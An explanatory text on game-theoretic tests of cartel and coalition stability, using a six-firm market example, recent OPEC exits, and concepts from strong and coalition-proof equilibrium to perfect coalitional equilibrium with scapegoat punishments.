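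In the six-firm price-leadership market with rising costs, three is the only cartel size that passes the standard test. A member of a five-firm cartel earns 0.151 and would earn 0.158 by leaving if the other four stayed together. But the four-firm cartel would lose another member, and each outsider would then earn 0.142. A member that foresees this stays in the cartel. If firms have this foresight and move one at a time, cartels of three and five are both stable. The full six-firm cartel is still unstable, because a firm that left would earn 0.183 instead of 0.167 and could rely on the other five to stay.

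Foresight has the same effect in the Cournot market, where no cartel passed the standard test. If firms can leave only one at a time, a five-firm cartel holds because its members expect any further departure to end with all six firms competing. The cartel breaks if two firms can leave together.

Diamantoudi identified cartels only by their size. Kamijo and Nakanishi point out that this misses a reason to leave. A member may leave hoping that an outsider will take its place, so that the cartel returns to its old size and the departing firm earns an outsider's profit. Yoshio Kamijo and Shigeo Muto (2006) therefore tracked which firms belong to the cartel, and also let firms join or leave in groups. They found that a cartel can be stable if its members earn more than under competition and no other arrangement would make some firms better off without harming others.

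In the six-firm price-leadership market, only cartels of five and six meet this condition. The three-firm cartel passes the standard test but fails this condition, because insiders and outsiders would all earn more in the full cartel. Kamijo and Nakanishi reach a similar conclusion in a model where firms join or leave only one at a time. The cartel can choose any price, including one that does not maximise its profit, and can use the price to reward or punish outsiders.

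These theories predict quite different outcomes for the same six firms, so whether a cartel lasts depends not only on foresight but also on whether firms can leave in groups, whether they can return, and how firmly each group can commit itself.

### Departures from real cartels

After a member has left a real cartel, the others have often had to decide quickly whether to keep colluding. Germany's large cement producers shared out their market during the 1990s. Readymix, one of the largest, was dissatisfied with its share and broke away around the end of 2001. The cartel collapsed and cement prices fell steeply. This is closer to the case where the others stop colluding than to the case where they keep prices high while the defector expands. The competition authority raided the producers in 2002, so nobody can tell whether a smaller cartel would eventually have formed.

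Until July 2013, the Russian producer Uralkali and its Belarusian partner Belaruskali exported potash, a fertiliser ingredient, through a joint trading company that handled about two-fifths of world exports. Uralkali then left, accused its partner of selling outside the joint company, and announced that it would produce at full capacity. Belaruskali continued on its own, while the main North American producers kept their own export partnership. In January 2014 Uralkali agreed to sell to China at $305 a tonne, down from about $400 a year earlier.

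This resembles the three-firm example, where two firms facing one large rival do better apart, but only loosely, because the producers had different costs and governments were closely involved. Uralkali's accusation also suggests that secret cheating came before the open departure.

OPEC has survived several exits, including Qatar's in 2019 and Angola's in 2023 (NDTV Profit, *UAE Quits OPEC*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates was a much larger loss, with about 14% of OPEC's capacity by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate (Drilling Contractor, *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC*, 2026). The Emirates' energy minister said that his country had not consulted Saudi Arabia or any other member (IBTimes UK, *What UAE's Shock OPEC Exit After Nearly Six Decades Means for Oil*, 2026). He also said that it had chosen a time when leaving would have little effect on the oil price or on the other members.

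The others stayed together. By September the seven core members of OPEC+ had finished reversing a cut of 1.65 million barrels a day that they first agreed in 2023, and then held their targets steady through December, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026). Further cuts of about two million barrels a day across most members remained in force until the end of the year. In the six-firm market, leaving is most profitable when the others stay together.

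The war with Iran still makes it hard to see how the Emirates' exit has affected prices. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose to nearly $113 a barrel on the day of the announcement and stood at almost $118 at the end of October, when most Gulf members were still pumping well below their targets. Wood Mackenzie expected the exit to matter more from 2027, when the Emirates could expand and a contest for market share might push prices sharply lower. The Emirates' energy ministry promised to add output gradually.

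Iraq has since used the possibility of leaving to seek a larger quota. On 29 November 2026, OPEC+ postponed its plan to base the 2027 targets on a review of each member's capacity, as Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*. The review had put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq considered too low. The members kept their existing targets for the first quarter of 2027 and put off deciding later targets until June, unless market conditions allow an earlier meeting.

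Suppose one firm in the six-firm market can earn 1/9 by leaving and demands that much to stay. The other five do better by agreeing, because they keep 1/36 each instead of 1/45. But if a second firm successfully makes the same demand, the remaining four keep only 1/144 each.

A senior Iraqi official told Reuters that Saudi Arabia had rejected Iraq's request for a higher quota and that Iraq was leaning towards suspending its OPEC membership, according to Report's *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership amid capacity clash* (2026). EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026) reports that by the next day the Iraqi oil ministry had denied that the country was considering suspending its membership or leaving, though Iraq was still asking for the higher quota.

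## Tests of whether any group can profitably break an agreement

Several cartel members who want more than their quotas can cheat together without openly leaving the cartel. To test an agreement against this, game theorists hold the actions of everyone outside the group fixed, as they do for a lone cheat, and ask whether the group could do better by changing its own actions. They call any such change a deviation, whether it breaks a collusive agreement or sets one up. Holding outsiders' actions fixed suits agents that all act once and at the same time, because nobody can respond before the profits come in.

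Suppose k firms in the six-firm cartel secretly agree to produce more while the others keep to 1/12 each. The group's best joint output is (6 + k)/24, which earns each member (6 + k)²/(576k). The same method shows what a group can gain by starting to collude. If all six firms are competing at the Cournot output of 1/7 each, k of them can agree to cut their joint output to (k + 1)/14, and each then earns (k + 1)²/(196k).

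| Firms in the group | Each member's profit from cheating on the full cartel | Each member's profit from cutting output under competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49/576 (0.0851) | 1/49 (0.0204) |
| 2 | 1/18 (0.0556) | 9/392 (0.0230) |
| 3 | 3/64 (0.0469) | 4/147 (0.0272) |
| 4 | 25/576 (0.0434) | 25/784 (0.0319) |
| 5 | 121/2880 (0.0420) | 9/245 (0.0367) |
| 6 | 1/24 (0.0417) | 1/24 (0.0417) |

Any group smaller than the whole cartel gains by cheating on it, although five firms together gain less than 1%. Under competition, any group of two or more firms gains by cutting output, because the outsiders' outputs are fixed and cannot rise in response.

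### Strong Nash equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced strong Nash equilibrium in 1959. An agreement passes his test if no group can change its actions together so that every member gains while everyone else's actions stay fixed. A single agent counts as a group, so a strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. All the agents together also count as a group, so no other outcome is better for everyone.

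These two requirements often conflict. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, give the example of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The game has no strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation.

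The six-firm market has the same problem. Currarini and Marini prove that a Cournot market of this general kind has exactly one Nash equilibrium, so only the Cournot outputs could be a strong Nash equilibrium. Those outputs fail the test because any group of two or more firms would gain by cutting output together. Since neither collusion nor competition passes, the test is a poor guide to what these firms will do.

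Moreno and Wooders argue that the test is too strict. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to cooperate should not count against mutual defection, because either player would break that agreement at once.

### Coalition-proof equilibrium

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. When a group of such players deviates, it is only making another agreement, which its own members might break. Their definition therefore starts with one player and works up to larger groups:

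1. For one player, with everyone else's actions fixed, a choice is coalition-proof if it is the player's best.
2. For two players, an agreement is self-enforcing if neither gains by changing its own action. It is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing agreement is better for both.
3. For n players, an agreement is self-enforcing if every smaller group's part in it is coalition-proof, with the actions of the rest fixed. It is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing agreement is better for all n.

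In the six-firm market, an agreement among all six to cut output to the cartel quotas is not self-enforcing, because each firm would cheat on it. Agreements among smaller groups fail for the same reason. A pair does best by cutting output to 3/28 each, which earns each firm 0.0230, but either firm could earn 0.0258 by producing 9/56 instead.

Any self-enforcing agreement among k firms has to be a Nash equilibrium among them, given that the other 6 − k firms produce 1/7 each. With equal outputs, this means

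q = (1 − (6 − k)/7 − (k − 1)q)/2,

and the solution is q = 1/7 for every k. A group that cannot bind its members therefore ends up back at the Cournot output. This makes Cournot competition coalition-proof, and no other outcome qualifies because no other outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, applied the concept to Cournot markets and to several other economic problems.

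Moreno and Wooders prove that an outcome is coalition-proof if it is the only one left after players repeatedly rule out actions that are always worse than some alternative. This result covers the prisoner's dilemma and the two-firm Cournot market. With six firms, elimination rules out only outputs above 1/2, so the result doesn't apply and the direct argument is needed.

Mistrust also limits joint cheating on a cartel. Two firms that cheat on the full cartel would earn the most together by producing 1/6 each, but either could then earn more by producing 1/4. Their self-enforcing output is 2/9 each, which earns each firm 0.049, compared with 0.042 from keeping to its quota. Three firms would produce 3/16 each and earn only 0.035 each. A group of three or more therefore gains nothing by cheating together unless it can bind its members to a plan.

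Collusion can pass the test when the colluders' interests coincide. In a game that Moreno and Wooders describe, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 each pay player 3 a penny. If all three choose independently at random, player 3 wins a penny on average. Players 1 and 2 can reduce that average to zero by using a shared coin toss to choose the same face. Neither has any reason to cheat the other, since they always win or lose together.

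This game has no coalition-proof equilibrium under the original definition, which does not allow for the shared coin. When Moreno and Wooders let players randomize jointly, the agreement to use the coin becomes the only coalition-proof equilibrium. Two programs could coordinate in the same way with a shared list of random numbers, without exchanging messages during the game.

### Choosing among stable cartels

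Thoron (1998), in *Formation of a Coalition-Proof Stable Cartel*, applied coalition-proofness to a game in which each firm chooses only whether to cooperate. She proved that the game's Nash equilibria correspond one to one with the stable cartels of d'Aspremont and colleagues, and that exactly one of these cartels is coalition-proof. Like the original stability test, the game leaves out secret cheating on quotas.

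In the six-firm price-leadership market, the stable three-firm cartel is not a strong equilibrium, because the three outsiders would each earn 0.167 instead of 0.142 if they all joined. But any one of them could then earn 0.183 by leaving. If only two joined, each would earn 0.151 but could earn 0.158 by leaving. Neither move is self-enforcing, so the three-firm cartel is coalition-proof.

The test is more useful when more than one cartel size is stable. *Stable Cartels* (Donsimoni, Economides and Polemarchakis, 1986) showed that under price leadership, if firms are efficient enough relative to demand, two cartel sizes may be stable, one of which includes every firm.

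Suppose that in another six-firm market, cartels of three and six are both stable, and a member's profit M(k) and an outsider's profit F(k) both rise with the cartel's size k. Because the full cartel is stable, M(6) is at least F(5), which is larger than F(3). The three firms outside the small cartel therefore gain by joining it together. None of them would want to leave afterwards, alone or with others, because leaving would earn them at most F(5). The small cartel therefore fails the test and the full cartel passes. The same reasoning favors the largest stable cartel whenever members' and outsiders' profits both rise with cartel size.

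Shinohara (2007), in *Coalition-proof Equilibria in a Voluntary Participation Game*, found a similar pattern when agents decide whether to help pay for something everyone can use. His example with three identical agents has equilibria with one contributor and with two, but only those with two are coalition-proof. Unlike Thoron, who assumed identical firms, Shinohara allowed agents to differ, and he needed further conditions to show that only the equilibria with the most contributors are coalition-proof.

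### Limiting the size of the group

Computer scientists face a related problem when they design protocols, the rules by which separate programs exchange information. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, proposed a test with a limit on the size of the deviating group. A plan σ is k-resilient if, for every group C of at most k agents, every alternative plan τ for that group and every member i of C,

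uᵢ(σ_C, σ₋C) ≥ uᵢ(τ_C, σ₋C).

Here uᵢ is the payoff of agent i, and σ₋C denotes the actions of everyone outside the group. A 1-resilient plan is a Nash equilibrium. A plan fails the test for k-resilience if any group of at most k agents could deviate so that even one member gains, whatever happens to the other members. Abraham and colleagues chose this strict condition because one agent might control the others in its group by hijacking them, threatening them or promising them side payments.

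In a game from Joseph Halpern's lecture slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each gets 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but two players can gain by switching to 1 together.

With three or more players, the outcome in which two choose 1 is a strong equilibrium, because those two earn the most anyone can and the others cannot gain without them. But it is not 2-resilient. If one of the other players controlled one of the two, it could switch that player to 0 and itself to 1, raising its own payoff from 0 to 2.

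Halpern notes that k-resilient equilibria do not always exist when k is greater than 1. The six-firm market has none, because any pair of competing firms can gain by cutting output together.

A designer can sometimes create resilience, as Abraham and colleagues did for agents that each hold a share of a secret. Any m agents can recover the secret by pooling their shares, but each is tempted to collect the others' shares and withhold its own. In Abraham and colleagues' solution, a trusted mediator deals new shares in every round. The shares encode the real secret with probability α and a dummy value otherwise. The agents cannot tell which until they have exchanged shares, and the process ends if anyone withholds one.

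Suppose an agent gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 4 if only it does and 0 if nobody does. Withholding a share earns it at most 4α on average, so it has no reason to cheat if α is 1/4 or less. The protocol also deters cheating by any group of fewer than m agents. Abraham and colleagues show how to replace the mediator with exchanges among the agents.

A size limit makes sense for software agents when something keeps groups small. For example, an operator might know that an attacker could take over at most two of its ten agents, or might let each agent message only a few others. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election*, designed a fair way for programs to elect a leader when every program can message every other. It withstands colluding groups of up to k programs if there are more than 2k programs in total, so the guarantee covers only groups that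 make up less than half of the programs.

Abraham and colleagues justified the limit on group size in 2006 by arguing that large groups are hard to form and coordinate. This argument is less convincing when agents can send a proposal to fifty others as easily as to two, or when one owner runs many copies of the same program.

### Disagreement over the tests

Under strong equilibrium, a group can break an agreement with a plan that its own members would not keep. Ali and Liu make a similar objection to using strong equilibrium in repeated games, where it allows deviating players long-term plans that may not be credible. The objection matters less when a group can bind its members. For instance, if two of the six firms had the same owner, they could hold to 3/28 each and profitably deviate from the Cournot outcome.

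*Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium* (Xue, 1999) argues that coalition-proofness has a different flaw, which is that it considers further deviations only by members of the deviating group. In one of the paper's examples, an agreement pays three players 2, 2 and 1. Players 1 and 2 could switch together and get 3 each, leaving player 3 with nothing. Neither would gain by changing again, so the deviation counts as self-enforcing and the original agreement fails the test. But player 3 would then gain by changing its own action, which would make the payoffs 1, 4 and 1. Player 1 would get less than under the original agreement, so it would refuse to join the deviation if it foresaw this.

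This objection holds only if player 3 learns of the plan before everyone acts. Xue assumes open negotiations before the game, in which groups announce their plans and others can respond. If players 1 and 2 plan in private, player 3 cannot respond in time, and coalition-proofness is the better test.

Under Xue's own test, a Nash equilibrium fails only if a group can start a chain of objections leading to another equilibrium that passes the test and makes every member of the group better off. The six-firm Cournot market has no other Nash equilibrium, so competition passes this test too.

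| Test | Who may deviate | What deviators can commit to | What survives among six firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | One agent | Its own action | Cournot competition; the full cartel fails |
| Strong Nash equilibrium | Any group whose members all gain | Any joint plan, even one its members would break | Neither collusion nor competition |
| k-resilience, with k of 2 or more | Any group of up to k agents in which at least one gains | Any joint plan, even one that harms some members | Neither collusion nor competition |
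| Coalition-proof equilibrium | Any group whose members all gain | Only a plan that no subgroup would break | Cournot competition; collusion fails |
| Coalition-proof stable cartel | Any group that gains by changing who belongs to the cartel | Only a change that no subgroup would undo; members cannot cheat on output | A three-firm cartel under price leadership with rising costs |

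## How a repeated agreement can punish a group that breaks it

When the same firms compete repeatedly, a group that would gain by cheating today may hold back because of what it would lose later. The threat that deters a lone cheat, a permanent return to Cournot competition, is open to renegotiation because all six firms would rather go back to earning 1/24 each than keep earning 1/49. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that firms would carry out such a threat. Firms that believe a cartel can last have little reason to abandon it permanently over one instance of cheating.

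### Punishments that the punishers want to keep

Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and never leads to a situation that is worse for everyone than another situation the same plan can lead to. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. The Cournot threat fails because the plan includes both a situation where each firm earns 1/24 and one where each earns only 1/49. Playing Cournot in every period, whatever happens, passes because the plan then includes nothing better for the firms to return to.

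Collusion can also survive if the punishment hurts the cheat and leaves the others at least as well off as before. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cheat has to cooperate for a while as the other player defects. The other player gets the game's highest payoff during that time, so it has no reason to end the punishment early.

The six firms can do something similar. Suppose that after a breach, the cheat sells nothing for two periods while the other five produce 0.14 each. All six then return to their quotas. During the punishment the price is 0.3 and each of the five earns 0.042, slightly more than its cartel profit of 0.0417, so none of them wants to forgive the cheat early.

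The cheat must be willing to accept this punishment. If it sells anyway, it can earn at most 0.0225 in that period, and the punishment starts again. Earning nothing for two periods and then 1/24 forever is worth the same as earning δ²/24 in every period, so accepting is at least as good if δ²/24 ≥ 0.0225, which requires δ to be at least 0.735. At that level the punishment also deters the original breach, because the firm gains 25/576 once and then loses 24/576 in each of the next two periods. Ruling out forgiveness therefore raises the patience the cartel needs from 0.67 to 0.735.

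Farrell and Maskin worked out the limits for two patient firms. When the firms choose quantities, they can share the monopoly profit in any proportion that gives each more than one-ninth. When they compete on price, each needs almost a third, and the punishments have to involve random prices. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a faulty step in the proof of the general conditions and repaired it with slightly stricter ones.)

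The weak test compares only situations that arise under the same plan. In the two-period shutdown, the five active firms earn 0.21 in total, but the market could yield 0.25. All six firms would gain if they cut total output to 1/2 and gave the cheat a small share of the extra profit. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strong test, which a plan fails if any situation under it is worse for everyone than some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. Plans that pass the strong test do not always exist, and patient firms that compete on price have none.

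Ariel Rubinstein had proposed a still more demanding condition in *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (1980). A plan meets it if no group, after any history, can gain by switching to another long-term plan of its own. Since all the firms together count as a group, even the punishments must keep total profit at its maximum. The six-firm market has no such plan when firms discount the future. Keeping total profit at 1/4 means keeping total output at 1/2, so a firm's five rivals never produce more than 1/2 between them. The firm can then earn at least 1/16 in every period by choosing its best output, whatever punishment the plan prescribes. All six firms would therefore have to receive at least 1/16 each, or 3/8 in total, which is more than the maximum of 1/4.

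Rubinstein's main theorem concerns players who care only about their long-run average payoff. A price war of any fixed length does not change that average. He proved that these players can sustain the same set of payoffs even if the plan must remain stable after every history.

Some theorists think this literature makes forgiveness too easy. Farrell and Maskin describe a proposal by Geir Asheim in which the original plan remains in force as a social norm, and any player can insist on returning to it. Suppose the firms agree to call off a punishment. One of them could then cheat on the new deal and invoke the old plan, under which both sides had broken the rules and neither is punished. A firm that foresees this will distrust an offer to call off the punishment. Forgiveness may also be difficult for software agents, which may have no way to renegotiate if they cannot exchange messages or if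 their owners have fixed their rules in advance.

Farrell and Maskin studied only two players. Their results extend to three or more, but they were not convinced that the concept should be extended too, because some players might renegotiate without the rest.

### Perfect coalitional equilibrium

Ali and Liu allow any group to act at any point in the game, but limit what it can agree on. In the 2026 version of their paper, a group's members can agree on what to do in the current period, but they cannot commit themselves for later periods or change what everyone expects to happen next. Rubinstein's groups can bind themselves forever.

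Suppose that the plan calls for certain actions after some history, and that a group can bring about the outcome a′ instead. The group gains by doing so if, for every member i,

(1 − δ) vᵢ(a′) + δ Uᵢ(after the breach) > Uᵢ(under the plan).

Here vᵢ(a′) is the member's payoff in the current period, and Uᵢ is its expected average payoff per period from then on. A plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no group can gain in this way after any history, including those in which someone has already broken the plan. When groups have only one member, the condition reduces to subgame perfection.

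Ali and Liu give the example of three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, who decide each month which two of them will share a room. Each has a favourite roommate.

| | Alone | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's payoff | 1 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Bella's payoff | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Carol's payoff | 1 | 3 | 2 | – |

If they chose only once, every arrangement would fail. For instance, when Ann and Bella share, Bella would rather be with Carol, and Carol would rather be with Bella than alone.

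In the repeated version, Ann and Bella can share every month under the following plan. If Bella and Carol break it and room together, then from the next month Ann and Carol share and Bella is left out. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 afterwards, instead of 2 throughout, so she refuses if

3(1 − δ) + δ ≤ 2, that is, δ ≥ 1/2.

The punishment is stable for the same reason. Once Bella is alone, she and Ann would both like to share again. But if they do, Bella and Carol become the pair from the next month and Ann is left out, so Ann refuses under the same condition. If Ann and Carol broke that arrangement, Carol would be left alone. So each possible breach would hurt one of the two people who commit it.

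Carol would gain from the first breach. She would get 2 instead of 1 that month and 3 from then on, because Ann is her favourite. But she cannot break the plan without Bella, so the plan does not need to punish her. Ann, who did nothing wrong, would drop from 3 to 2.

Perfect coalitional equilibrium assumes that groups know exactly what will follow a breach, which may seem arbitrary. In the 1980s, Joseph Greenberg assumed more cautious players, who deviate only if they would gain under every continuation that the prevailing standard of behaviour allows. Yet according to *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* (2026), the largest of Greenberg's standards that treats all histories alike consists of exactly the paths that a perfect coalitional equilibrium can produce.

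### Why shared punishments fail

Many theories of collusion use punishments that treat every firm alike, such as a permanent return to Cournot competition or a price war that lasts a few periods. Ali and Liu's Theorem 3 covers all plans in which identical players act identically after every history. Such a plan can be a perfect coalitional equilibrium only if, in a single round, no group could gain by deviating from the best outcome with identical actions, so that this outcome needs no threat of punishment.

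The reasoning is short enough to repeat for the six-firm market. Let w be the lowest average profit to which the plan can ever reduce the firms. When they are at that point, all six can produce 1/12 for one period and earn 1/24 each, and whatever follows cannot be worse than w. They leave the punishment in place only if

w ≥ (1 − δ)/24 + δw, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/24.

The worst punishment would have to be as profitable as the cartel, so a lone firm would lose nothing by cheating and would exceed its quota, however patient the firms were. Even permanent Cournot competition fails this standard, because the six firms could always agree on a single period of higher profits.

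The conclusion about the Cournot threat, which game theorists call "grim trigger", depends on the assumption that a group can hold its members to the agreed actions for one period. If it cannot, the truce fails, because each firm would exceed its quota during the good period. The one-shot tests showed that the Cournot outputs are safe from any group whose members can cheat on one another, so in this case the Cournot threat survives joint cheating. It is still open to renegotiation, which restores the cartel along with the threats that give each firm a reason to keep to its quota.

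### Punishing one member of the group

An unequal punishment avoids the problem. A group breaks the plan only if all its members agree, so the punishment only has to make one of them refuse. Ali and Liu call that member the scapegoat. After a joint breach, the scapegoat receives the same punishment as a firm that cheated alone, and its partners are not punished. The members know in advance who the scapegoat will be, so that member refuses to join and the group never forms.

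Ali and Liu build such a plan by extending a method that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin introduced in 1986 for players who act alone. In that method, the other players first hold the cheat to its minmax, the lowest payoff they can impose on it. They then move to an arrangement that gives the cheat less than it would get if another player had cheated. Ali and Liu extend this to groups by choosing a scapegoat from each group after every history. If some players refuse to carry out a punishment, or all of them call it off together, they count as a group that has broken the plan, and one of them becomes the next scapegoat.

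Their Theorem 1 assumes that no two players have exactly the same interests, meaning that no player's payoff is just a rescaled version of another's. Under this assumption, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax can last if the players are patient enough. Patient players with different interests are thus no harder to restrain in groups than alone. In the six-firm market, five firms with enough capacity can push the price to zero, so each firm's minmax is zero. The theorem then covers an equal split of the monopoly profit, very unequal splits, and outcomes in which every firm earns less than under competition. It shows that groups need not destroy collusion, but gives no reason to expect collusion rather than another outcome.

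The exception for identical interests is narrow. Suppose two players each get 1 if they coordinate on one pair of actions and 0 otherwise. They can always switch to the good outcome together, and any punishment for one also punishes the other, so every perfect coalitional equilibrium gives them 1. But if one of the bad outcomes pays one player slightly more than zero and the other slightly less, a plan can punish one without punishing the other. Patient players can then end up with payoffs close to zero.

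In the six-firm market, suppose the scapegoat's profit drops to 1/48, half its cartel share, in every period after the breach. It produces 1/24 instead of 1/12, while the other five raise their output to 11/120 each. The price stays at 1/2, and each of the five earns 11/240, which is 10% more than before, so they would lose by forgiving the scapegoat.

If two firms cheat together, each earns 1/18 for one period. The scapegoat refuses to join if

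(1 − δ)/18 + δ/48 ≤ 1/24, that is, δ ≥ 2/5.

A firm that cheats alone earns 49/576 for one period, and the same condition then requires δ ≥ 25/37.

| Firms that cheat together | Each member's profit for one period | Lowest δ at which the scapegoat refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49/576 (0.085) | 25/37 (0.68) |
| 2 | 1/18 (0.056) | 2/5 (0.40) |
| 3 | 3/64 (0.047) | 1/5 (0.20) |
| 4 | 25/576 (0.043) | 1/13 (0.08) |
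| 5 | 121/2880 (0.042) | 1/61 (0.02) |

A firm that defects alone is the hardest to deter, because it takes advantage of five restrained rivals and keeps the whole gain. If firms are patient enough for a plan to deter each of them from defecting alone, they are more than patient enough for it to deter groups.

The table assumes that the members split the gain equally. A pair could instead let the scapegoat sell more than its partner, which can accept a smaller share because its own profit will rise after the breach. With the split most favourable to the pair, its threshold rises from 2/5 to 5/8, still below 25/37. If all outputs are public, the firms can prevent this by agreeing in advance that the scapegoat will be whichever member earned less. That member earned at most 1/18, so the threshold returns to 2/5. Side payments raise the same problem, and secret ones are harder to deal with.

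These calculations check single constraints and do not construct a full equilibrium. Permanently cutting the scapegoat's profit to 1/48 would not work without some further threat. While the other five produce 11/24 in total, the scapegoat could raise its own output to 13/48 and earn 0.073, three and a half times its allotted profit. Threatening it with a profit of 1/48 would not deter it, since it already earns that.

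The two-period shutdown does better. Suppose that after any breach one member of the guilty group sells nothing for two periods while the other five produce 0.14 each. The scapegoat is the member that earned least from the breach, leaving aside any firm that was already shut down, unless that firm acted alone. We can then check every group:

- While the cartel is running, the lowest earner in any group gets at most 49/576 from the breach. Its extra gain is at most 25/576, and it then loses 24/576 in each of two periods.
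- During a shutdown, the lowest earner among the active firms in any group gets at most 0.05 instead of 0.042, and then earns nothing for two periods.
- A shut-down firm that sells on its own earns at most 0.0225 and starts its punishment again.

None of these breaches is profitable if δ is at least 0.735, the same threshold at which the shutdown deters firms acting alone. So the full six-firm cartel can be a perfect coalitional equilibrium at ordinary levels of patience.

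Ali and Liu acknowledge that their definition may give groups too much power, since members of a group need not fear that some of them will cheat the others in the same period. They therefore also studied a coalition-proof version. As players become very patient, this version allows the same payoffs, so the main conclusion of Theorem 1 holds under either definition.

### When nobody can tell who cheated

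Ali and Liu assume that everyone sees which group broke the plan, but the outcome alone may not show which group it was. If Ann and Bella were supposed to share a room and both end up alone, Carol cannot tell which of them refused. Firms often know even less about one another and may see only the market price.

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modeled a cartel whose members cannot see each other's outputs and whose demand varies at random. A low price may mean that a member cheated or that demand fell. The firms keep to the cartel output until the price falls below a trigger level. They then all compete for a fixed number of periods before returning to the cartel.

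If the plan works, nobody cheats, and every price war follows from an unexpected drop in demand. Even if the firms know this, they still have to carry out the price war, because a firm that expected the others to overlook low prices would start to cheat.

A price war of this kind punishes every firm alike, but the firms have no obvious alternative. Suppose the six firms responded to a low price by picking one firm at random to punish. A firm that had cheated alone would have a one-in-six chance of earning 1/48 from then on and a five-in-six chance of earning 11/240. The average is exactly 1/24, the same as its share under the agreement, so the threat would not deter it. A punishment that only moves profit between firms works only if they know which firm cheated. If they don't know, they have to destroy some of the profit, and then all six would like to call off the punishment.

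We can estimate how much the noise reduces profits. Suppose δ is 0.95 and the price falls below the trigger 10% of the time when all six firms keep their quotas and 90% of the time when one cheats. (The random shifts in demand average out, so expected profits at given outputs are the same as before.) To deter a lone cheat, the firms then need price wars of at least four periods at the Cournot output. With four-period wars, they spend over a quarter of their time at war, and each earns about 0.036 per period on average, 87% of its share in an undisturbed cartel.

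With a less informative price, the cartel fails altogether. Let ε be the chance of a low price when everyone complies and η the chance when one firm cheats. More frequent false alarms lower the value of the cartel and with it the loss that a cheat risks. However patient the firms are and however long the wars last, this strategy can support the full-cartel quotas only if

η − ε > (49/24) ε, or roughly η > 3ε.

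Cheating must make a low price about three times as likely. Otherwise the firms would have to try a smaller cut in output.

Groups are also harder to detect than lone cheats because they lower the price less. The price drops from 0.50 to 0.29 when one firm cheats as profitably as it can, to 0.33 when two firms maximise their joint profit, and only to 0.46 when five do. A trigger set to catch a lone cheat might therefore miss a large group, although each member also gains very little.

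The difficulty grows with the number of agents. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) analysed cooperation in large populations where random noise affects what others observe of each individual. They showed that cooperation is impossible when the observations can carry much too little information per person relative to how heavily people discount the future. Groups that rely on collective punishments, such as price wars, need far better conditions to cooperate than groups that can single out individuals.

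A cartel's ability to choose whom to punish therefore depends partly on which facts are public. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied the reverse of Green and Porter's market, with secret prices and public sales figures for each firm. George Stigler had described such markets in 1964, when he first raised the problem of imperfect monitoring. Sales figures are also imperfect evidence, because a firm may gain customers by luck. But unlike a single market price, they differ from firm to firm, which gives a cartel some basis for choosing whom to punish.

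## Secret side payments, identical agents and binding commitments

To choose a scapegoat, a cartel needs to know what each member of a guilty group gained. It may not be able to tell this from output figures, because one member can sell more than its share and pay another for helping. According to Ali and Liu, the effect of these side payments depends on whether outsiders can see them.

### A buyer and two suppliers

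In their example, a buyer wants up to 10 units per period and values each unit at 1. Two suppliers can each produce all 10 units at no cost, so trade creates a surplus of 10 per period.

If the three traded only once, the core would contain a single outcome, in which the buyer gets the whole surplus of 10 and the suppliers get nothing. If either supplier earned anything, the buyer and the other supplier could exclude that supplier and split its share.

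Suppose instead that each supplier receives 3 in every period, which leaves 4 for the buyer, and that the discount factor is 2/3. The buyer and one supplier could secede, trade only with each other, and share 10 instead of 7.

If everyone can see the payments, the following plan deters them:

- If a pair trades alone and the buyer gets 4 or more that period, all later trade follows the core, and the suppliers earn nothing.
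- If the buyer gets less than 4, the original terms resume as if nothing had happened.

In the first case, the seceding supplier gets at most 6 once and nothing afterwards. Its average payoff is at most (1/3)(6) + (2/3)(0) = 2 per period, so it prefers to keep earning 3. In the second case, the buyer loses money in the current period and gains nothing later, so it refuses. Therefore, no price is acceptable to both the supplier and the buyer.

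Ali and Liu's Theorem 4 extends this to other games. If all payments are public and the players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible division that gives each player more than its minmax. This holds even for players with identical interests. Without payments, no punishment could set them against each other, but once they can pay each other, they disagree about who should pay, and a plan can use that disagreement to deter them from defecting together.

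Now suppose that the other supplier can see the pair trading alone but cannot see the price, so the plan can no longer depend on which of the two gained. If every secession leads to the core, the buyer can give its partner the whole surplus of 10 in the first period. The partner then averages 3.33, which is more than 3. The buyer gets nothing in that period and 10 in every later period, for an average of 6.67 instead of 4.

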